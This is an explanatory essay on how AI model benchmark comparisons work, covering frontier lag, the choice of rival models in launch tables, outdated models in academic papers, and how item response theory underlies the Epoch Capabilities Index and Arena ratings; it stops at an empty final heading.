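# Comparing new AI models with older rivals, and how leads at the AI frontier are won, measured and lost

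## What does it mean for one AI model to be ahead of another?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually announce a new model with a table comparing its test scores with those of competing models. Journalists often report from the table that the new model has beaten its rivals or caught up with them. Whether that is true depends on the tests, the settings used for each model, and which of its competitors' models the company included. The age of the rival model matters more than most readers would guess, because a model that led in August can be well behind the leaders by the following April.

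### Tests, releases and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. AIME 2026 is a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, while in SWE-Bench Pro a model makes changes to real software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. AIME 2026 was nearly saturated by April 2026. *Kimi K2.6*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its new model of that name, gives the model and three rivals scores between 96.4 and 99.2.

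To compare models over longer stretches, Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It recalculates the whole scale as new results come in, so scores change slightly. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, 151.4 in its study of how long past leaders lasted, and 151.0 in the data of 1 September 2026. Mixing versions would create false gaps, so the Kimi comparisons below all use the September data.

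A release is when a developer makes a particular trained model available to outside users, and one name often covers several models. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, then the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano twelve days later. Their ECI scores are 158.6 for Pro, 156.5 for GPT-5.4, 149.3 for Mini and 146.3 for Nano. The spread of about twelve points is equal to most of a year's progress for the best models. Kimi K2.6 is better than Mini and Nano but worse than the other two, so a claim that it is "better than GPT-5.4" is ambiguous unless it specifies which model is meant.

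Kimi K2.6 is also an open-weight model. Moonshot AI published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and run it. GPT-5.4 is closed, and users can reach it only through its developer's service. Many companies can host an open-weight model, but some do it better than others, so Moonshot AI recommends its own service to anyone who wants to reproduce its published scores. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the real gap between the two groups is larger than the gap in their scores.

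A model's rank can also change considerably with its reasoning effort. Most current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the user can choose how much of this they do, typically from "low" up to "xhigh" or "max". More effort takes more time and money. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that rates models on a chess-style scale, rated GPT-5.5 at 2054 on xhigh and 1938 on low. Kimi K2.6 was rated 1936, so a tester who ran GPT-5.5 on low would have reported a tie. The ratings are also noisy, since GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on medium than on high. The ECI doesn't show these differences, because Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 the same score on its low and xhigh rows.

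The frontier at a given date is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by then. If model i came out on date r_i and scores s_i, the frontier on date t is

F(t) = max { s_i : r_i ≤ t }

which is to say a running maximum. It never falls. It stays flat until some release beats everything before it, and then it jumps. On the ECI it stood at 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 153.1 when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. GPT-5.4 Pro took it to 158.6 the following March. By November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, though on a later version of the scale.

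Most new models do not reach the frontier, and some fall short by a margin too small to detect. Claude Opus 4.6 scores a tenth of a point below GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out two months earlier. The definition has an exact cutoff, so Claude Opus 4.6 does not count as a frontier model on the central scores, even though those scores are estimates.

### Three claims in one headline

"Ahead" in a headline can mean that a new model beats a rival's older model, that it beats the best model available that day, or that its developer is ahead of other developers. People easily switch between these meanings.

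The coverage of Kimi K2.6 is typical. Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI launches new model with improved coding and agent capabilities* (2026) correctly reported that it matched or outperformed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two named benchmarks. On one of these, SWE-Bench Pro, Moonshot AI lists 58.6 for its own model and 57.7 for GPT-5.4, the best of the rivals. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 ...* went further, saying that the model "keeps pace with the top models" on coding and agent benchmarks but falls behind on reasoning. Moonshot's full table has 31 rows with a score for at least one rival. Kimi K2.6 has the best score in four of them, two of which score the same test in different ways. Someone who read only the headlines could have believed any of these three claims.

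GPT-5 was the best model in the world when it came out on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 1.0 point more on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot could have announced that it had beaten GPT-5, but even that would have been generous. Epoch AI's 90% margin for Kimi K2.6 runs from 149.4 to 152.6, which includes GPT-5's score of 150, so I would call it a tie.

The best model available on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, which had been out for six weeks. Kimi K2.6 trailed it by 7.6 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, and the gap grew to 10.7 points. Both gaps are well outside the margin of error. GPT-5.4 Pro's range starts at 156.1, more than three points above the top of Kimi K2.6's.

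The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test or index, and the comparator is the rival model. That week, Kimi K2.6's score gap was a lead of 1.0 points or a deficit of 10.7, depending on the comparator. Among OpenAI's models, it leads o3 (April 2025) by 3.9 points and trails GPT-5.2 (December 2025) by 2.3. It outscores every model in Epoch's data released before 18 November 2025. A developer in Moonshot's position can look like the leader of the field just by picking a comparator from the previous autumn. Moonshot did not do so here, as the oldest rival in its table was about ten weeks old.

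It is harder to say whether one developer is ahead of another, because each releases a succession of models and also has unreleased work. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, it beat the best model then available by almost three points. GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it 23 days later. Nobody trains and tests a model of that kind in 23 days, so OpenAI must have had most of it built while Google held first place. The scores show that Google's released model was ahead of OpenAI's in those weeks, but they reveal little about which developer was ahead overall.

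Which model is ahead can also depend on the field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra joint first with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

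We can call a developer the leader if its released model is at the frontier, and a follower if its best model is below it. Moonshot has always been a follower by this definition. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months.

### Lag, catching up and keeping pace

Those seven months are a backward lag: the time since the frontier first reached the level the follower has now. For a model with score s on date t, it is

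L = t − min { u : F(u) ≥ s }

Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0. GPT-5 Pro fell just short of that in October 2025, at 150.3, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November, 153 days before Kimi K2.6 came out. So Moonshot was about five months behind. This differs from the forward lag, which is how long Moonshot would need to reach the level of GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag is uncertain because the score has a margin of error. If Kimi K2.6's true score were at the bottom of its range, GPT-5 would have passed it in August, and the lag would be 256 days.

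If a new model really does beat an older frontier model such as GPT-5, its backward lag must be shorter than the older model's age. That is useful to know about a follower, but it doesn't show whether any other model is further ahead.

Catching up means a follower's lag is shrinking. Keeping pace means the lag stays about constant, or at zero, while the frontier moves. Both describe change over time, so scores from a single point in time can't establish either. Moonshot's releases over a year are a better test. The scores come from Epoch AI, and the gaps and lags are calculated from them.

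| Model | Release | ECI | Frontier that day | Score gap | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 140.6 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 6.9 | 207 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 4.2 | 204 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 6.9 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 7.6 | 153 days |
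| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 5.2 | 133 days |

Between the first two releases, the lag hardly changed while the frontier rose by almost three points, so Moonshot was keeping pace. It then began catching up, and the lag fell from 204 days to 133. But between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.6, the score gap widened from 4.2 points to 7.6 even though the lag shrank by seven weeks. Both figures are right, because the frontier was climbing quickly that winter and a given number of points represented less time than before. Whether Moonshot appeared to be gaining or slipping back therefore depended on whether the gap was measured in time or in points.

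The trend is less secure than it looks. Kimi K3's error margin alone would allow a lag anywhere from 84 to 217 days. All five figures are also for release days, when a follower's lag is shortest. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, scored slightly below Kimi K2.6 and so did not reduce the lag. On 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot's best model was 239 days behind.

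## Which rival should a new model be compared with?

Kimi K2.6 narrowly leads GPT-5 and trails GPT-5.5 Pro by a wide margin. Both results are real, but they support different claims. A launch table misleads people when it supports one of those claims and the headline above it makes the other.

### What each comparison can answer

Anyone who wants to know which model leads today needs to compare the new model with the best public model on release day, whichever company made it. This choice of rival goes out of date fastest, and testers don't always agree on which model is best. Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index of several benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own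 set of 206 professional tasks, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. A company launching a model in late November 2026 would have needed to compare it with both.

It makes sense to compare models of the same age to find out which company was building better models at a given time. According to Le Recul's French comparison, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, so neither company had time to respond to the other. Astra's two-point lead on the ECI, which Lee reported, is therefore a fair measure of what the two companies had built by then, though it is small relative to the index's margins of error.

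This gets harder when the models are months apart, because the developer of the newer one has had longer to improve its methods. At the frontier's pace of about 14 ECI points a year, a rival that is d days older starts with a handicap of roughly

14 × d / 365

points. For a rival two months older, that comes to 2.3 points. Kimi K2.6 came out 256 days after GPT-5, which makes the handicap nearly ten points, and it won by one.

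Buyers mostly want to know what they get for their money, so they should compare models that cost the same per finished task at a stated level of effort. List prices, which developers quote per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), can be badly misleading. Anthropic charges half as much per token for Claude Opus 5.5 as for Fable 5.2. But Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, found that Fable 5.2 could be cheaper to use, based on Anthropic's own figures for FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 on high effort cost $6.72 a task on average, while Opus 5.5 on maximum effort cost $12.82 for a nearly identical score. On maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did on the cheaper xhigh setting. For open-weight models that people run on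 their own machines, size matters in much the same way as price, since it determines how much hardware they need.

Comparing a new model with a rival's previous generation, or with its developer's own earlier models, is a good way to find out what level it has reached. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model of November 2026, 57 points, level with GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship from September, at about 15% of the cost per task. A business that was happy with GPT-6 Astra can use that to decide whether to switch. But GPT-6.2 Sol isn't a leader, because Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's model at 65. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These results show existing customers how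 much they would gain by upgrading, but not how either model compares with Anthropic's or Google's.

None of these comparisons can show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. That requires comparing the model with a person. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

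### When an older rival is a fair choice

Sometimes outsiders can't test the newest rival. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 but at first opened it only to selected cybersecurity teams, and Franzen reports that it was still in limited release on 9 November. Most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use Gemini 4 Argon, so Argon was the relevant rival for them. On FrontierCode 2.0, Carbon scored 41.1% in Anthropic's table, far above the 26.3% that Cognition, which makes the test, gives Argon in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

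A model can also be public and still hard to test. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and either blocked flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some questions in independent tests therefore got no answer and others got an answer from the wrong model. Some evaluators withheld their private questions altogether because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. This leaves testers with either a blend of two models' scores or a score on fewer questions, so a complete result for a slightly older rival may be more informative.

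Some readers also need a comparison with an older model. A hospital that still uses GPT-4o wants to know whether a possible replacement beats GPT-4o, and it may not care who leads. An older comparator is fine in all these cases as long as the claim is equally narrow. A developer can reasonably claim that its model is "better than GPT-5, released in August 2025", but it needs different evidence to claim that the model is "better than OpenAI".

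### Launch tables from 2023 to 2025

Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Google compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. The companies had tested their models differently. OpenAI had given GPT-4 five example questions with answers and let it answer once. Google had Gemini write out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough attempts agreed, Google took the majority answer, and if not, it used a single answer.

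Google's technical report also gave results for both models tested the same way. GPT-4 won by 86.4% to 83.7% when each model was given five examples, and Gemini won by 90.0% to 87.3% when each made 32 reasoned attempts per question. The more elaborate method added 6.3 points to Gemini's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's, so the winner depended on the method even when both models were treated equally. The five-example result, which used a single attempt, is probably more relevant to people who ask a question once and read the answer. GPT-4 was also an out-of-date rival, as OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo a month before. Gemini Ultra did not reach the public until February 2024.

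Anthropic's table for Claude 3, in March 2024, used GPT-4's original scores from a year earlier. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Claude 3 Opus got 84.9% and GPT-4 got 67.0%. Anthropic added in a footnote that engineers had since reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo, using better prompts. Microsoft's researchers had got 87.8% on HumanEval, which put Claude 3 Opus about three points behind instead of eighteen ahead. Anthropic left GPT-4 Turbo out of the table because it had limited the comparison to models on sale whose makers had published results, and OpenAI had not published a matching set for that model. The footnote was honest, but many people who see a table don't read its footnotes.

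xAI's chart for Grok 3, in February 2025, used a rival that was less than three weeks old, so the comparator was fine. The problem was the number of attempts. On AIME 2025, that year's edition of the mathematics competition, xAI credited Grok 3 with 93.3%, which came from asking the model each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. OpenAI's o3-mini appeared with its score for a single attempt, and on a single attempt Grok 3 scored below o3-mini on high effort.

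A majority vote can raise a model's score a great deal. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of its attempts and spreads its mistakes over many different wrong answers. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer gets far fewer, so the vote is almost certain to pick the right one. Users can do this too, if they are willing to pay for 64 answers. But a chart that compares one model's vote over 64 attempts with its rival's single attempt can't show which model is better at mathematics.

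### Two announcements eight days apart

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. By Franzen's account, the launch table compared the pair with GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. One of the two new models led on 13 of the 15 lines.

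The rivals were well chosen, since GPT-6 Astra was 67 days old and still OpenAI's best model, and Carbon was 12 days old. The settings were less even. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Carbon 41.1%, but Fable ran on xhigh effort and Carbon on medium. Several rows had no score for Carbon. Anthropic noted that the companies had used different tasks on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. The count of 13 combines Fable's results with those of Mythos, which most customers can't use.

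Astra's 42.8% at least came from Cognition, which had published the figure in October, rather than from Anthropic. Cognition also published a score of 45.5% for Opus 5.5. So Fable 5.2 scored 6.3 points higher on this test than Astra, OpenAI's best model, but only 3.6 points higher than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic was already selling.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the OpenAI column in Anthropic's table was out of date after eight days. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, which cut Fable 5.2's lead over OpenAI from about eight points to about three. The price comparison went out of date just as quickly. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Fable 5.2 cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then cut its price by 20%, and both companies' models now list at $8 per million input tokens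 and $40 per million output tokens.

OpenAI chose Anthropic's eight-day-old model, Fable 5.2, as its rival. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the main comparison was on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, and 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. The difference between these leads shows that the older GPT-6 Astra was already 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on this test, even though Fable 5.2 had beaten it on FrontierCode.

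OpenAI also disclosed that Fable's score leaves out nine tasks that a fallback model had answered. The two scores therefore cover slightly different sets of tasks, and it's unclear from the totals alone which model that favours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's "new frontier model", a term developers tend to use for the top model in their own range. Astra came second on Artificial Analysis' index, so it was not at the frontier there by the stricter definition.

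Google had also released Gemini 4 Neon by 26 November. Kan and colleagues called it an impressive improvement, though still overrated, so the Google column in Anthropic's table may also have needed replacing within three weeks.

| New model | Announced | Main rival shown | Rival's age | Rival's successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | GPT-4 | 267 days | GPT-4 Turbo, a month before |
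| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | GPT-4 | 356 days | GPT-4 Turbo, four months before |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | o3-mini | 17 days | o4-mini, two months after |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 67 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days after |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 days | None by early December |

Five launches are too few to prove a trend, but the two oldest tables were out of date the day they appeared. Anthropic's November 2026 table was current when it appeared and stayed current for about a week.

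### Academic papers that test old models

A company that looks bad in a rival's launch table has a strong reason to respond quickly. Academic papers are rarely corrected this way, and they take much longer to come out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models in published studies lag behind the frontier. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a language model to select, from the titles and abstracts, the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They coded a smaller sample themselves to check the results.

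For each paper, they took the highest-scoring model it tested and calculated

gap = F(e) − s

where s is that model's ECI score and F(e) is the frontier on the date e when the paper's researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate one. It ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, and it grew by about four points a year. In early 2026 the most common best model in a new paper was GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, it was GPT-3.5 or something older still.

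Testing an old model is fine if the conclusion is about that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general, and the odds of this rise by 23% a year. Newspapers can then report a finding that GPT-4o mini missed certain diagnoses as a finding that AI can't diagnose patients. Readers often can't work out what the researchers tested, either. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts disclose whether it was on.

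Two quite different habits could produce a gap like this. Researchers might test the best model they can get and then wait a year for a journal to publish the results. Or they might test a weak model to begin with. For a paper published on date p, the distance between the tested model and the frontier that a reader sees is

F(p) − s = [F(p) − F(e)] + [F(e) − s]

The first bracket is how far the frontier moved between the test and the paper's publication. The second is how far the tested model was behind the frontier on the day of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor measure only the second, so in principle their figure excludes publishing delay.

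In practice it hasn't quite, because only 18.4% of the papers' full texts give the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay, and 3.83 if they assume a full year. So there is a gap under all of these assumptions, but its size depends heavily on the assumed delay.

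For the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an ECI score, the median is 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure of 10.45. This is the only estimate that doesn't require guessing dates. It may be too low for the whole literature, since researchers who record their dates may also choose models more carefully. Medical papers are also overrepresented relative to coding papers, because they give dates far more often. Still, the 10.45 figure alone probably gives readers too exact an idea of how outdated the research is.

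The better evidence that researchers choose weak models comes from 4,014 papers that tested a model when its developer had already released a higher-scoring one from the same family. The two models were released within 90 days of each other. Publication delays can't explain this, because 3,641 of the papers still fit this description even if we assume a year's delay for the undated ones.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. The median was 12.63 points, but 2,588 of these papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's release by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, lowers the median to 8.54. The main analysis also treats "ChatGPT" with no version given as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is sometimes wrong. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median gap fell from 10.45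 to 9.01.

They did not test why researchers use older models, but cost and limited access are plausible reasons. The data don't support the suspicion that researchers pick weak models to make AI look bad. Papers with negative conclusions were, if anything, slightly closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, by 0.29 points, though the 95% confidence interval includes zero. A large gap doesn't make a paper's conclusion false, because a newer model might fail the same test, but someone would have to rerun the test to find out.

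Journals can ask researchers to include a stronger model or explain why they didn't. If stronger models come out during peer review, the best remedy is to date the comparison clearly and, where possible, rerun it before publication.

### A short procedure

The same few steps would improve a launch table, a news story or a journal article.

1. Print each model's release date beside its score, along with the date of the test. A reader can then see at once that a rival is nine months old.
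2. Give every model the same number of attempts, the same tools and a comparable level of reasoning effort. If no single setting is fair to both, show two, as Google did in its technical report on Gemini.
3. Include the best public rival on the day, and explain any omission. If the readers are buyers, add a rival with a similar cost per task.
4. Update the comparison when a newer rival appears or when the test itself changes. In September 2026, Le Recul found that other comparisons were giving Fable 5.1 a 66 to 61 lead over GPT-6 Astra. The figures came from an outdated version of the index, and on the current version the two models were tied at 53.

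## How can models tested in different years be put on one scale?

Epoch AI explains its index with three math tests that show why old and new models are hard to compare. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the American mathematics competition. GPT-5, released 29 months later, got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GSM8K is too easy for GPT-5, and FrontierMath would be far too hard for GPT-4. Epoch's data has scores for both models only on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 is clearly much better on that test, but 1% is about as low as a score can go, so the size of its lead is unclear.

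Scores that low are also mostly luck. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 3% on OTIS Mock AIME, three times GPT-4's score, but on GSM8K it scored 82% to GPT-4's 92%.

Tests can also stop separating the strongest models. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores for 34 models released up to March 2026. The five best coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of these scores came from the developers themselves, so different test settings could easily account for the 1.3-point gap. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol came out, the blogger datamager considered GPQA Diamond finished too, a label he or she applies once the top models should score above 90%.

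Percentage points are a poor measure of the gap between two models, even when both have taken the same test. A model that scores 90% gets nine answers right for every wrong one, so its odds of success are 9. At 96% the odds are 24, and the model makes 60% fewer mistakes. Going from 50% to 56% is also a six-point gain, but it raises the odds only from 1 to 1.27 and cuts mistakes by 12%.

Odds can also mislead when scores are very close to the ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, points out that some benchmarks contain many errors. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores about 97%, so odds stop rising at about 32, however good the model is.

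### Item response theory

Exam boards solved a similar problem decades ago. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has new questions every year, yet universities can compare a score from 2015 with one from 2025. Item response theory (IRT) makes this possible by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The US government has used IRT to assess the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

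In the simplest version, each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty d, and only the difference between them matters. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, or σ(θ − d) for short. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. One unit higher it is 73%, then 88%, then 95%. It never quite reaches 100%, so the ability scale has no top. The formula can also be rearranged as

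ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − d

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. If two models take the same test, subtracting one model's equation from the other's removes d and leaves the difference in their abilities. Models that score 90% and 96% are 0.98 units apart, while models that score 50% and 56% are 0.24 units apart.

Benchmarks also differ in how sharply they separate models. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from getting most of them wrong to getting most of them right. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the score climbs slowly. The ECI therefore gives each benchmark a slope α as well as a difficulty D:

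P = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

Here C_m is the ability of model m, given by its ECI score, and P is the model's predicted score on benchmark b. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
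| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML for ranking models close to its level of difficulty, but it also stops being useful sooner. If the frontier advances by 14 ECI points a year, its score would rise from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

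### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model, A, took only an old test and got 50%. A new model, C, took only a new test and got 73%. Those two scores can't be compared. But a third model, B, took both tests and got 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. These four scores are enough to place all three models on one scale using the simplest version of IRT.

1. Set the difficulty of the old test at 0. Any number would do, since only differences matter.
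2. A got 50% on the old test, so its ability is also 0.
3. B got 88% on the old test, which puts its ability at 2.
4. B got only 27% on the new test, so the new test must be one unit above B, at 3.
5. C got 73% on the new test, so C is one unit above that, at 4.

C is therefore four units ahead of A. We can predict from the same numbers that C would get about 98% on the old test and A about 5% on the new one, and anyone with access to the models could check. To use a scale like the ECI's, we could fix A at 130 and B at 150. Each unit would then be worth ten points, and C would score 170.

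C is linked to the old test only through B. If B had scored 92% on that test instead of 88%, B's estimated ability would be 2.4, the new test would be rated harder, and C's estimated ability would rise to 4.4 even though C's answers were the same. The link is weakest when B's score is near 100%, where the difference between 98% and 99% would move C by 0.7. A reliable scale needs many models that, like B, took both tests, with plenty of scores in the middle of the range.

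### How the ECI is built

Ho and colleagues applied the version with slopes to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the number they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since such models do little to link the tests. A program then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

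They didn't tell the program when each model was released or how much computation was used to train it. Even so, the ability of the best models rose in a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI fixes these models at 130 and 150, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year, close to Epoch AI's more recent figure of 14.

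The predictions fit the scores well but far from perfectly, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Ho and colleagues also compared the models' estimated abilities with their time horizons, which the research organisation METR calculates from how long people take to do the tasks a model can do. The estimated abilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, while scores on single benchmarks explained a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks captures something that one benchmark misses, though METR's tasks are mostly about software.

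Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian version of the method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified margins of error as one reason. The program now generates thousands of sets of abilities and difficulties that are all plausible given the data, rather than looking for a single best set. A model's ECI is its average score across those sets, and its 90% margin runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 don't vary between sets, so those two models have no margin. Every other model's margin measures the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

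The new version also makes it easier to compare two models directly. Readers can subtract one model's ability from the other's in each plausible set and count how often the difference is positive. This is better than calling a tie whenever the models' margins overlap, because the errors in their scores may be connected. For example, if FrontierMath is harder than the program estimates, every model that took it is underrated.

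Perfect scores are a problem for this method because the odds at 100% are infinite. Epoch AI therefore treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, which makes the odds 999 to 1. A cutoff of 99.99% would make them 9,999 to 1. The test results can't show which cutoff is right, but the choice affects the index, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. It probably matters most for the newest models, which get the most perfect scores.

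### Ratings from votes

Arena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models without a set of correct answers. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings R_1 and R_2, the chance that the first one wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_1 − R_2) / 400))

This is the simplest IRT formula with a rival in place of the question. The 10 and the 400 come from Elo, the chess rating system, and only set the units. A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the votes, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. Elo updates the ratings after each game, which makes sense for chess players because they improve or decline. A released model mostly stays the same, so it's better to fit all the votes at once, as Bradley–Terry does. Two models that never faced each other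 can still be compared if they faced some of the same opponents.

A rating gap translates into a chance of winning, but the essay *General capability* argues that it has no meaning beyond beating rivals. Arena's votes also depend on what visitors ask and what they can judge. If both replies look right to someone who can't check the mathematics, that person votes on style. The ratings of two models could then converge even while one was pulling far ahead in mathematics. An Elo scale can therefore saturate in practice even though it has no maximum.

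The ECI leaves out ratings like these because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Votes are also expensive to collect, while Ho and colleagues could mostly reuse published results.

### Weighted averages

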